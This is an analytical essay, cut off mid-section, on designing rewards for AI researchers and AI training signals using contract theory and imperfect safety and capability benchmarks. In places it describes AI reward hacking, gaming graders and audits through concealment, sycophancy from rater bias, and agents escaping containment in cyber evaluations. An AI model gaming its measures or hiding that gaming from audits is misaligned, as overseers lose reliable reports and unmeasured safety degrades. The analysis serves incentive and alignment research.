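# Rewarding AI researchers on several imperfect measures of safety and capability

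## What is being rewarded, and what the measures miss

Rewarding AI research is a problem in incentive design. A designer, which may be a manager, a funder, a laboratory or a team that trains models, sets the reward that a researcher earns. The research has several aims, and the designer can observe each one only through an imperfect measure. A measure is an observed number that stands in for something the designer values, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a marking rule). Economists call the designer the principal and the researcher the agent, and study their relationship in contract theory. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the field's best-known model of work with several aims.

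Suppose a laboratory employs a team to build an assistant that talks to an airline's passengers, looks up and changes their bookings, and issues refunds. Each year the laboratory pays the team a bonus based on scores for capability, reliability and safety. The laboratory is invented, but published tests produce similar scores for all three.

This team consists of people, but AI systems now carry out research too, and "researcher" here includes them. A research agent is an AI system that uses tools to work through research tasks over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the results. A person learns the terms of a reward in advance and decides how to work accordingly. For an AI system, the reward is usually a training signal. A scoring procedure assigns a number to the system's output, and training adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour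 more likely. This can change what the system does even if it doesn't know the terms. A designer can also score several versions of a system and keep the one that scores highest, which is closer to promotion than to pay. A single training signal built from several scores is called a composite reward.

### The rewards in use

People are paid in salary, bonuses and equity. OpenAI advertised a "head of preparedness" job, which involves reducing harms from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). Equity at the company averages about $1.5 million per worker, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, and some staff have also received retention bonuses. Equity rises with the value of the whole firm, so it rewards a team's safety work only as far as investors notice that work.

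Publications, grants and prizes reward researchers outside the firm as well as inside it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes choosing 60 projects from more than 800 applications, after a first sift on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. These grants already reward researchers on five measures, all of them human judgements.

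Researchers are also rewarded with compute, which is time on the specialised chips that AI experiments need. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, spoke of "the carrot of compute and promo" in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Andrew Dai, another former Google researcher, said in the same article that colleagues who want more compute often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, the company's main model. This is effort substitution, the shift of effort away from one task when another earns more. Dai's account is one side of a dispute. He now runs his own startup, and Google replied that its process sends compute to the most important priorities. Unlike salary, compute is also an input to the next round of research, so a team that gets more of it this year can run more experiments and may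 score better next year for that reason alone.

### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, usually averaged over many of them. One current measure is the share of tasks an AI agent completes on GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 165 GAIA tasks and on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that closely resembles the airline case.

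Reliability is whether the system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability means something only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Average accuracy, in their view, measures capability alone. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency makes the difference concrete. They run every task five times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and compute

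consistency of a task = (2p − 1)²

before averaging over tasks. Five successes out of five give 1. Four out of five give 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. Two systems with the same average accuracy can therefore get very different consistency scores, depending on whether their failures fall on the same tasks every time.

Safety is the extent to which a system avoids causing harm, with severity counted as well as frequency. The same researchers compute it as

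safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

where a violation is a breach of a rule such as "do not change a booking without authority" and severity runs from 0.25 to 1. If the assistant breaks a rule on 20 tasks in 100 and the average severity is 0.5, its safety score is 0.90. This is a narrow sense of the word. It covers the damage a system does while bungling a legitimate job and leaves out hostile users and the system's own aims. The wider sense is nearer to what UK AISI funds: research into AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control.

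The three quantities do not automatically move together. Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Recent models broke the safety rules much less often. A laboratory that rewards only accuracy can't count on consistency improving too.

### Noise, distortion and gaming

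Noise is variation in a measure that the researcher's work does not cause. Repeated runs of the same task gave different outcomes even with temperature, the setting that controls random word choice, at zero where a model allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for every model tested. This noise can greatly affect a bonus. The cleaned airline part of τ-bench has 26 tasks. If the assistant had a 70 percent chance of success on each, independently, the score from one pass would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A team that had really improved its system by three points would often see its score fall. Averaging five passes reduces the standard deviation to about 4 points.

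More runs don't reduce distortion, the mismatch between the work that raises a measure and the work that creates value. The airline set has only 26 tasks because an earlier check found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50. A team that tunes its assistant to a wrong key raises its score but makes the assistant worse.

A subtler distortion arises when a safety test mostly measures capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then correlated this score with results on tests that researchers used to measure safety. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between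 two anonymous models. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. A correlation with a composite tends to exceed one with any single noisy test, so this comparison somewhat overstates how closely the two safety tests track capability. Still, a team offered a safety bonus for its MT-Bench score could apparently earn it by training a larger model.

Those models are old, and the finding has a limit that would also apply to new ones. A correlation across finished models does not show how one team's next month of work, which a bonus would influence, will change the score. A low correlation also does not show that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test can be unrelated to both capability and safety.

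Gaming is raising a measure by work that adds little or none of the value it stands for, as when an agent looks up a benchmark's answers online. A less obvious example comes from the consistency formula, where a task that succeeds in three runs of five adds 0.04 to the sum and a task that fails every time adds 1. The team can therefore raise its reliability score by making the assistant give up on every task where it is uncertain. Whether that counts as gaming depends on the tasks. Pan and colleagues class it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. Giving up on work that the assistant does well three times in five, just to raise the score, is different, but both get the same score.

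Distortion can cause harm even when everyone acts in good faith. Gaming happens only when a researcher or a training process finds and exploits the gap between a measure and what it is meant to track, and stronger rewards give more reason to look for that gap.

### Why safety is the hardest to measure

The harms that matter most are rare. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a tail risk as a low-probability risk that can have large consequences. Measuring such low probabilities takes enormous samples. After n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Five passes through 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. If all were clean, the true rate of serious failure could still be 2.3 percent, and even that limit is too optimistic because the runs repeat the same 26 situations. The strictest level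 of one industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 clean, independent tests, whereas estimating an accuracy near 70 percent to within a few points takes several hundred.

Harm also appears late. The laboratory pays its bonus in December, but a refund flaw may surface the following summer, after the team has moved on. When the safety work succeeds, no accidents follow, but luck could produce the same result. Records from systems in use are of limited help because incident reports seldom include the hours of operation or the number of tool calls, and Pan and colleagues decline to turn incident counts into rates.

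Passing a test also shows only how a system behaves under the conditions of that test. They argue that evidence about an AI system holds only for the exact configuration that produced it, so a new prompt, tool or model version means testing the affected parts again. They also cite cyber evaluations in which agents got past their containment, or used an open network route, and affected real systems, which an accuracy score would not have shown.

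Some safety properties can still be measured without much difficulty. Wrong charges and refunds, the most common violation on τ-bench, happened often enough to count, though an AI model judged them and can make mistakes. The measures miss violations that are rare and severe, which may account for most of the expected harm.

### The weighted sum and its units

The simplest way to turn three scores into one reward is a weighted sum, which contract theory calls a linear contract:

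reward = a + w₁ × capability + w₂ × reliability + w₃ × safety

Here a is fixed pay, and each weight w determines how much one more point on that measure earns. Suppose the airline team scores 70, 60 and 90 out of 100, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The sum is 35 + 12 + 27 = 74, and at $1,000 a point the bonus is $74,000 on top of salary. Few employers write down such a formula for AI goals. *AI in Incentive Plans*, a review in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that 58 of about 2,500 public companies included AI in executive incentives in their 2026 filings, and only 12 percent of the 58 used an explicit AI metric. But a manager who sets a bonus after looking at three scores may also be applying weights, perhaps without knowing what they are.

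The weights let a team make up for lost safety with gains in capability. A ten-point drop in safety costs the team $3,000, and a six-point gain in capability wins it back. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average to prevent this kind of offsetting, because a system that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the rest of the time would still average well. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead. The equivalent in a pay scheme would be a gate, a minimum on one measure that the researcher must meet before any other measure earns a reward.

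The weights also determine whether gaming the measures earns the team money. Suppose the assistant succeeds three times in five on ten of a hundred tasks, and the team makes it give up on all ten. Capability falls by 6 points and reliability rises by 9.6. Under the weights above, the sum changes by −3 + 1.92 = −1.08, so the team loses money. With the weights on capability and reliability swapped, the sum changes by −1.2 + 4.8 = 3.6, and the team gains $3,600 for making the product worse.

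How much a measure affects rewards depends on how much its scores vary, as well as on its weight. Suppose the standard deviation across the laboratory's teams is 10 points for capability, 5 for reliability and only 1 for safety, because nearly everyone scores around 90 on safety. After weighting, a typical difference between teams is worth 5 points of reward for capability, 1 for reliability and 0.3 for safety. Safety has 30 percent of the weight but hardly affects who earns more. One remedy is to rescale every measure to mean 0 and variance 1, as Ren and colleagues did before combining benchmarks. Safety then counts for as much as its weight suggests, but if most of the differences in safety scores were noise, rescaling magnifies that noise by the same factor.

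Stretching the scale unevenly changes more, because it alters how much one improvement earns relative to another. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines". A success probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. If the team's safety score is the percentage of tasks without a violation, going from 90 to 99 percent earns $2,700 and going from 99 to 99.9 percent earns $270. If the laboratory pays per nine, the two steps earn the same.

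Neither scale is right in every case. Where each failure does a fixed amount of damage, as with a wrong refund, the first step prevents ten times as much damage as the second and should earn the larger payment. Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with permanent catastrophes, and in a simple model of those, each additional nine makes the expected time before disaster ten times longer. Paying by nines is also hard to do with limited testing, because a team with no observed failures gets an infinite score.

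### What each kind of study can show

Mathematical theory can prove that a reward scheme must fail under certain assumptions about effort, noise and preferences, but it cannot show how often those assumptions hold in laboratories. Experiments on people can establish cause and effect because the experimenter can assign pay at random. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, a registered laboratory trial, assigns participants to a fixed wage, ordinary performance pay, or a contract that tolerates early failure and rewards later success, but its task is running a lemonade stand, which is quite different from AI research. Field evidence is closer to research work. A study summarised by The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, found that cash bonuses for papers in prestigious journals raised scientists' submissions but had no effect on their success in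 publishing. Training experiments on AI models let the designer set the reward exactly and repeat the run, but a model in training has no career, salary or rival job offer. Tests of AI systems that do research use realistic tasks and can detect gaming as it happens, but many score a finished system without varying its reward. Observation of benchmarks and laboratories covers the real setting, but causes are hard to separate there because pay, talent, compute and company strategy all change together.

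No published trial appears to have compared AI researchers' work on capability, reliability and safety under different pay schemes. Most of the evidence therefore comes by analogy from other scientists, other occupations, and models in training.

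## Contract theory: how weights, noise and missing measures steer effort

A laboratory that pays its research team by a weighted sum of performance measures chooses the weights, and the team then chooses how to spend its time. Contract theory works out how the team would respond to given weights, then looks for the weights that lead to the best result. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) did this for jobs with several tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, paying teachers by test scores may make them work harder, but it may also make them neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills that the tests cover. Critics of such pay argued that a fixed wage would be better, and the model gives conditions under which they are right.

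### The model, step by step

Let e be the list of the researcher's efforts, with one entry for each task. An entry of zero means the researcher does as much of that task as they would for a fixed salary, out of interest or professional pride. A negative entry means the bonus has led them to do less than that. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, and several of their results depend on this.

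The designer gets a value of b′e, which is shorthand for b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ and so on. Each b is the worth of one more unit of effort on that task. The researcher bears a cost of ½e′Ce, where C is a square table of numbers. With two tasks the cost is

½c₁₁e₁² + ½c₂₂e₂² + c₁₂e₁e₂

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the one before. The cross-cost in the last term, c₁₂, is positive when the tasks compete for the same time and attention, so that more work on one makes work on the other harder.

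The designer sees the measures but not the effort, e. The measures equal Me plus noise, where each row of the table M shows how much each kind of effort raises one measure. The noise averages zero and has covariance S, a table with the variance of each measure on its diagonal. Pay is a + w′(Me + noise), a fixed amount a plus the sum of the measures weighted by w.

Most people prefer a certain income to a risky one with the same average. If r is the strength of this preference, the researcher treats a risky income as worth its average minus ½r times its variance. (This is exact under two assumptions Holmström and Milgrom make: normally distributed noise and a particular form of risk aversion.) The researcher therefore chooses e to maximise

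a + w′Me − ½e′Ce − ½r w′Sw

The last term doesn't depend on effort. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives M′w = Ce, or

e = C⁻¹M′w

The researcher works on each task until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns.

Now the designer can choose the weights. The fixed payment only moves money between the two sides, so the designer can use it to compensate the researcher for effort and risk and keep whatever is left over. The best weights are the ones that maximise the joint surplus, b′e − ½e′Ce − ½r w′Sw. Substituting the researcher's effort and differentiating with respect to w gives

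w = (MC⁻¹M′ + rS)⁻¹MC⁻¹b

A measure gets a high weight if it responds to the effort the designer wants, and a lower weight if it is noisy. The matrix inverse adjusts each weight for the others, because a reward on one measure changes effort on every task.

These are the best weights for a weighted sum, but another kind of scheme might do better. In 1987, Holmström and Milgrom showed that a linear scheme is the best possible when the agent adjusts effort continuously and can see results as they accumulate. They thought this suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Gabriel Carroll later showed that linear pay also gives the best guarantee when the designer knows only some of the actions open to the agent. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) mentions this result.

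### Capability and safety as two tasks

Suppose the airline team has two tasks, capability and safety, each with its own measure, so M is the identity matrix. One unit of effort on either task is worth 1, and r is 1. The noise variance is 0.25 for the capability score and 1 for the safety score, which is based on rarer events.

If the tasks don't compete (C is also the identity), each weight is 1/(1 + r × variance), which gives 0.80 for capability and 0.50 for safety. Effort on each task equals its weight, so the team puts in less than the 1 unit per task that would be ideal if the designer could observe effort directly. The designer accepts this because stronger rewards would expose the team to more risk, and the team would need more fixed pay to compensate.

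With a cross-cost of 0.5, the weights fall to 0.62 and 0.46. The table below keeps that cross-cost and varies only the noise in the safety measure. If the designer could observe effort, the team would put 0.67 units into each task. The last column gives the joint surplus as a share of what the designer could achieve in that case.

| Noise variance of safety measure | Capability weight | Safety weight | Capability effort | Safety effort | Share of possible surplus |
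|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.54 | −0.08 | 34% |
| no measure at all | 0.42 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.28 | 21% |

The best weight on the capability score falls by almost half as the safety score gets less accurate, even though the capability score is equally accurate in every row. The model's general lesson is that the right reward for one task depends on how well the designer can measure the tasks that compete with it. Ederer and colleagues summarise the consequence as weak incentives on all tasks, including the easily measured ones.

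If the laboratory has no safety measure but still puts a weight of 0.80 on capability, the joint surplus is only about a fifth of what a weight of 0.42 would produce. At a weight of 1, the true value of capability work, the surplus is negative and the laboratory would do better to pay no bonus.

Competition between tasks doesn't by itself justify weaker rewards. If each task has a noiseless measure, the formula reduces to w = b whatever the cross-cost, and the designer should reward each task at its full value. The same holds with noisy measures if the researcher is indifferent to risk. A missing measure does justify weaker rewards, because even a researcher who is indifferent to risk will move effort away from the task that earns nothing. In the example, removing the safety measure lowers the best capability weight from 1 to 0.5 even with r set to zero. Noise in the capability score lowers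 it only a little further, to 0.42.

The theory's account of noise has weak empirical support. If risk were as important as the model implies, firms would use less incentive pay where results are less predictable, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that research has not confirmed this. The argument from missing measures doesn't depend on risk aversion, so this evidence doesn't weaken it.

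The best weights also depend on whether the designer can adjust fixed pay. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) analyses a designer who pays only the weighted sum and so can't offset a generous bonus with a lower salary. This designer does best by giving up some useful work to keep more of its value. If scaling all efforts by some factor multiplies the cost by that factor to the power k, the best weight on each task is its true value divided by k. For the quadratic cost above, k is 2, so both weights are 0.50, whatever the cross-cost.

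All of this assumes that the designer knows b. Zuo also considers a designer who tries to learn it from past rewards, scores and results. An ordinary regression of results on scores gives biased estimates, because scores measure effort with error. The weights change effort but are unrelated to the noise in the scores, so a designer who has tried several sets of weights can avoid this bias by tracing how the resulting shifts in effort changed the results. The method needs unbiased scores and a record of the work's eventual value. A laboratory may have both for refund handling, but it is unlikely to have them for accidents that have never happened.

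### When flat pay is best

When safety has no measure, the best weight on capability simplifies to

w₁ = (b₁ − b₂c₁₂/c₂₂) / (1 + r × variance × (c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂))

The numerator is the value of capability work minus the value of the safety work it displaces, which is 1 − 0.5 in the example. If safety work were worth 2 instead of 1, the numerator would be zero, and the laboratory should pay no capability bonus even if it could measure capability perfectly. If it were worth more than 2, the formula would give a negative weight, which is a fine for good capability scores. Holmström and Milgrom point out that an agent who can freely lower a score would do so, so the best weight is then zero.

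The formula can also yield a stronger reward when work on one task makes the other easier. For example, the same logging tools may help the team find both ordinary bugs and unauthorised refunds. With a cross-cost of −0.5, the best capability weight is 1.26, which is more than capability work is worth in itself, because rewarding it also increases safety work that the laboratory can't measure.

Holmström and Milgrom's clearest case for flat pay is a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the work finished on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that, apart from pay, the contractor cares only about total hours, not how they are divided, and will work up to some number of hours without a bonus. They also assume that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured care. Under these assumptions, any bonus for finishing on time, however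 small, leads the contractor to spend all the hours on speed, which leaves the owner with nothing of value. With flat pay, the contractor will divide the hours as the owner wishes. Flat pay is therefore best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

The second assumption may not hold for AI research. If researchers care about safety and would work on it anyway, a strong capability bonus puts that work at risk. If they would do no safety work without a reward, flat pay has none to protect. The first assumption is also extreme. The cross-cost was 0.5 in the two-task example, and the best capability weight reaches zero only when the cross-cost rises to 1, where an hour on either task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other.

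The designer can also change how tasks are divided. Holmström and Milgrom show that, when two people share many tasks, each task should be one person's responsibility, and the tasks should be grouped by how easy they are to measure. The person with the easily measured tasks gets strong incentives, and the other gets weak ones. For the airline assistant, a separate safety team would let the laboratory restore the capability team's weight to 0.80, provided safety and capability work can be separated. Often they can't, since the people who train a model make many of the choices that determine how safe it is. Holmström and Milgrom see the same difficulty in factory work, where one worker controls both speed and quality.

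Employers can also restrict competing activities. In the model, the harder it is to measure someone's main work, the more side activities their employer should forbid. Holmström and Milgrom suggest this as one explanation for rigid bureaucratic rules.

### Measures that reward the wrong work

In the two-task example each measure responded to only one task, but most real measures respond to several kinds of work, including some that the designer doesn't want. George Baker showed in 1992 that an employer should weaken incentives when a measure gives the wrong relative credit to different actions, even if the employee is indifferent to risk. In 1994, Feltham and Xie worked out the best weights for several distorted measures at once. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described measures by their distortion and their risk.

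The geometry is simplest when there is no noise and C is the identity matrix, which means that all kinds of work are equally costly and don't compete. Effort is then e = M′w, so the only mixes of work the designer can bring about are weighted sums of the rows of M. These mixes form the span of the measures. The ideal mix is b itself. If b lies in the span, some set of weights produces it exactly. Otherwise the best the designer can do is the point in the span nearest to b, and the surplus, as a share of the maximum, is

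cos²(angle between b and the span)

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this for one measure. The same projection argument covers several.

Suppose the airline team can divide its effort among genuine capability work, safety work and gaming. The team might game the tests by tuning the assistant to give answers that the AI model grading both tests tends to score highly. This would raise both scores without improving the assistant, so b = (1, 1, 0). The capability score responds to capability work and gaming, so its row is (1, 0, 1). The safety score responds to safety work and gaming, so its row is (0, 1, 1).

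If the laboratory pays the full value of 1 for each score, a unit of gaming earns twice as much as a unit of either kind of genuine work. The team then puts effort of 1 into each kind of genuine work and 2 into gaming. This produces a value of 2 at a cost of 3, so the laboratory would do better with no bonus. The best weight on each score is one third, which leads to efforts of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The surplus is then one third of the maximum, and gaming still accounts for two thirds of the cost of the team's effort. Paying on the capability score alone would achieve a quarter of the maximum, so the second measure adds little, because the same gaming raises both scores.

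For a single measure with row y, Budde splits the loss into two factors:

share of possible surplus = cos²(angle between b and y) × y′y / (y′y + r × variance)

The first factor reflects the loss from distortion and the second reflects the loss from noise. For the capability score alone, with r and the noise variance both equal to 1, the share is ¼ × ⅔, or about 17 percent. Averaging five independent runs of the test cuts the variance to 0.2 and raises the share to about 23 percent, but more runs can't raise it above 25 percent because averaging doesn't reduce distortion.

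The angle between b and the measure is a reliable guide only if tasks don't interact. If they do, the measure should be judged by how closely the resulting effort matches the ideal effort. Budde gives an example in which the designer values only the first of two tasks, but work on the second makes the first easier. One measure tracks the first task alone. The other is distorted because it counts both tasks equally. Both have the same ratio of signal to noise by the usual definition. If the agent is sufficiently risk averse (r above 2), the designer gets more from the distorted measure. It rewards some supporting work that the agent should be doing anyway, and because that work makes the main task easier, the designer can obtain the same effort with less risky pay.

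In the quadratic model, a small distortion does little damage. For example, an angle of 10 degrees reduces the surplus by about 3 percent. The damage is small because the rising cost of effort makes the researcher shift gradually from one task to another as the weights change. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a setting without this gradual response. An AI agent passes through an intermediate state, useful only as a means, on its way to a highly valuable goal. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward gives the intermediate state even a small value, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying there forever, which leaves the designer's goal unmet. The best policy under the mistaken reward can therefore be completely different even if that reward points in nearly the same direction as the true one.

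A laboratory is more exposed to this kind of failure when researchers can put all their effort into one activity without diminishing returns. This is probably more common for an AI system in training than for a person with a varied job. For example, a small bonus for each new safety test might lead a person to write a few more tests than necessary, but an automated researcher might do nothing except write tests.

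### Adding an audit

A laboratory can reduce distortion by measuring the unwanted work and giving it a negative weight. Suppose it adds an audit that detects only gaming, with row (0, 0, 1). It can then raise the weights on the capability and safety scores to 1 and give the audit a weight of −2. A unit of gaming earns 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while each kind of genuine work earns its full value. The team does no gaming, and the surplus rises from one third of the maximum to all of it. The audit works because it brings b into the span of the measures, even though it adds no information about capability or safety.

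Audits are usually noisy, so a large negative weight on one exposes the team to risk. If the audit's noise variance is 1 and r is 1, the best weights are 0.5 on each score and −0.5 on the audit. The laboratory then gets half of the possible surplus, which is still better than one third.

The team may also be able to game the audit through a fourth kind of work, concealment. Suppose each unit of concealment lowers the audit reading by one, and concealment has the same cost as any other work. With the original weights of 1, 1 and −2, each unit of concealment earns the team 2. The team then does one unit of each kind of genuine work, no net gaming and two units of concealment, for a total value of 2 and a total cost of 3. This is as bad as paying full value for the two scores without any audit.

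The best response is to reduce all three weights to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which again gives half of the possible surplus. These are the same weights as for the noisy audit. Holmström and Milgrom explain in a footnote that the effort an agent wastes on manipulating a measure can have exactly the same effect on the best incentives as random error. So an audit that people can partly evade may still be worth having, but the laboratory should attach much less reward to it and to the scores it is supposed to protect.

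### What happens to qualities without a measure

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers can rarely escape these problems by measuring everything they care about, for the same reasons that contracts between people leave things out. Writing a complete specification is impossible or too costly, and some terms are too hard to enforce. In AI, the equivalent of an unenforceable term is a goal that nobody yet knows how to turn into a reward a system can learn from. The paper concludes that designers should plan for a lasting gap between the reward and what they want.

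In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the harm an AI system can do when its reward omits some of what people value. People value all L attributes of the world, but a resource constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. The designer rewards the system on only J of these attributes, where J < L, and the system keeps increasing its reward for as long as it can. They show that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level, because the system could raise its reward by moving any resources still devoted to that attribute to a rewarded one.

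Their example is a content recommendation service whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. Suppose the designer rewards only revenue and engagement, which each start at 2, while diversity and well-being each start at about 6.8. As the system shifts resources evenly to the rewarded attributes, utility rises from 17.6 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, as revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and diversity and well-being reach zero. The reward rises throughout, and a designer who tested the scheme early would see both reward and utility improve.

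The main theorem shows that optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute eventually brings utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set.) This tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns or when increasing it requires ever larger sacrifices in the others. The second is that at least one unrewarded attribute can fall far enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how low that attribute can go. For example, there may be no tolerable minimum for the safety of a system that can make payments or run code, whereas there may be one for diversity of content.

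This result is much bleaker than Holmström and Milgrom's, largely because it leaves out the cost of effort. In the two-task example with no safety measure, safety effort stopped falling at −0.28 because more capability work would have cost the team more than the bonus was worth. A smaller weight would have led to a smaller fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system has no effort cost to stop it, so it optimizes the reward to the limit, however small the reward is. People on a bonus are closer to Holmström and Milgrom's model. A long training run with plenty of compute may be closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, although no real run continues forever.

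The paper also proposes two remedies. The first is to make the system leave the unrewarded attributes exactly as they were, so that a gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard to enforce when the attributes are numerous and partly unknown. The second is for the designer to keep revising the reward, choosing the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use and changing the selection before the world has moved too far. In the recommendation example, the designer should reward revenue and engagement at first, since they start low, but has to stop or switch when all four attributes reach 5. This second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the system never lowers an attribute without gaining something for the reward, the system changes the world slowly compared with the designer's reactions, and the designer can see the current level of every attribute, including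 those missing from the reward. A laboratory that learns about refund flaws six months late can't revise its weights in time.

### A distortion index, and a test of it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems more directly. An AI system's work has N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among the qualities, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The designer gives quality i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ. The system acts as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

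measured quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives the system's behaviour, rather than the designer's real aims, which the system has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves when it is being evaluated with how it behaves when it is not.

The main proposition is that every unmeasured quality gets less effort than it should, unless the best solution already gives it none, and that total value is below the maximum. The proof is sound for this model. The distortion index Dᵢ is the effective weight divided by the true weight. For unmeasured qualities it equals 1 − λ, the lowest value of any quality. When the budget is fixed, effort has to fall for some qualities, and it always falls for those with the lowest index.

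For an AI reward model (a trained model that scores outputs), a designer can often calculate how strongly the score responds to each quality, which is rarely possible for a manager's judgement. Experts could supply the true weights. Wang and Huang propose using these to rank the qualities by the index before a system goes into use, to predict which it will overdo and which it will neglect. They attribute flattery to raters giving too much credit to pleasing answers, which leads the system to put too much effort into pleasing.

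A measured quality does not always gain effort when its reward weight exceeds its true weight (an index above 1), although they claim that it does. For example, suppose there are three qualities, each with a true weight of 1, and the output of each is the square root of the effort it receives. Effort on each is then proportional to the square of its effective weight, so with the true weights, each quality gets a third of the budget. Now suppose λ is 0.5, the first two qualities have reward weights of 4 and 1.5, and the third is not measured.

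| Quality | True weight | Reward weight | Effective weight = index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 33% | 78% |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 33% | 19% |
| Third | 1 | none | 0.5 | 33% | 3% |

The second quality's share of effort falls from 33 to about 19 percent, even though its reward weight is 50 percent above its true weight, because effort shifts to the first quality, whose reward weight is even further above its true weight. With a fixed budget, a quality gains effort only if its index is high relative to the others. For its share to rise in this example, the second quality's reward weight would have to exceed about 2.6.

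The reverse claim, that a reward weight below the true weight means less effort, is also false. With reward weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the first quality's share rises to about 50 percent, even though its reward weight is only half its true weight. The ranking claim, that qualities with a higher index get more effort, holds when all true weights are equal. Wang and Huang assume this in their proof but don't state it as a condition.

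If a laboratory worries that it is neglecting safety, it may raise the safety weight in the index above what it believes safety is worth. This does not guarantee more safety work if the capability weight is inflated even more. The laboratory has to compare the weights, and it should expect a large increase in any one of them to draw effort from every other quality, measured or not.

Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as AI systems acquire more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, such as whether the system uses it correctly, and many pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input to the next. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 qualities, 20 give 210 and 40 give 820. A laboratory that builds five tests per tool would cover 91, 48 and 24 percent of them respectively. The arithmetic is right, but it counts every quality equally.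 If most pairs matter very little, a small set of tests could still cover most of the value. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an unmeasured quality may improve alongside a measured one when the same work serves both.

In the linear model, a single score controls only one direction of effort, but that is enough if the direction is the right one. Budde's formula gives perfect alignment to a measure that weights every kind of work by its true value, however many kinds there are. Wang and Huang reject a single overall score for everything the system does, arguing that one number can control only one direction of effort out of many. Their proposition doesn't cover a score weighted by true value, because their model allows an evaluation to leave qualities out but not to combine them all into one number. The difficulty for a laboratory is finding a score that responds to each kind of work in the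 right proportion and keeps doing so once researchers earn money from it.

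## Theorems on when a weighted sum is enough

A laboratory can do without a perfectly proportioned score if it has several scores that are flawed in different ways. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) worked out when a rule based on such scores can induce the work a designer wants. They proved that if at least one rule that never penalises a higher score can do this, some weighted sum of the scores can too.

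### A fixed budget of effort

In their model, the researcher divides a fixed budget of effort among m activities, and the designer again sees only the scores. Score i is

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

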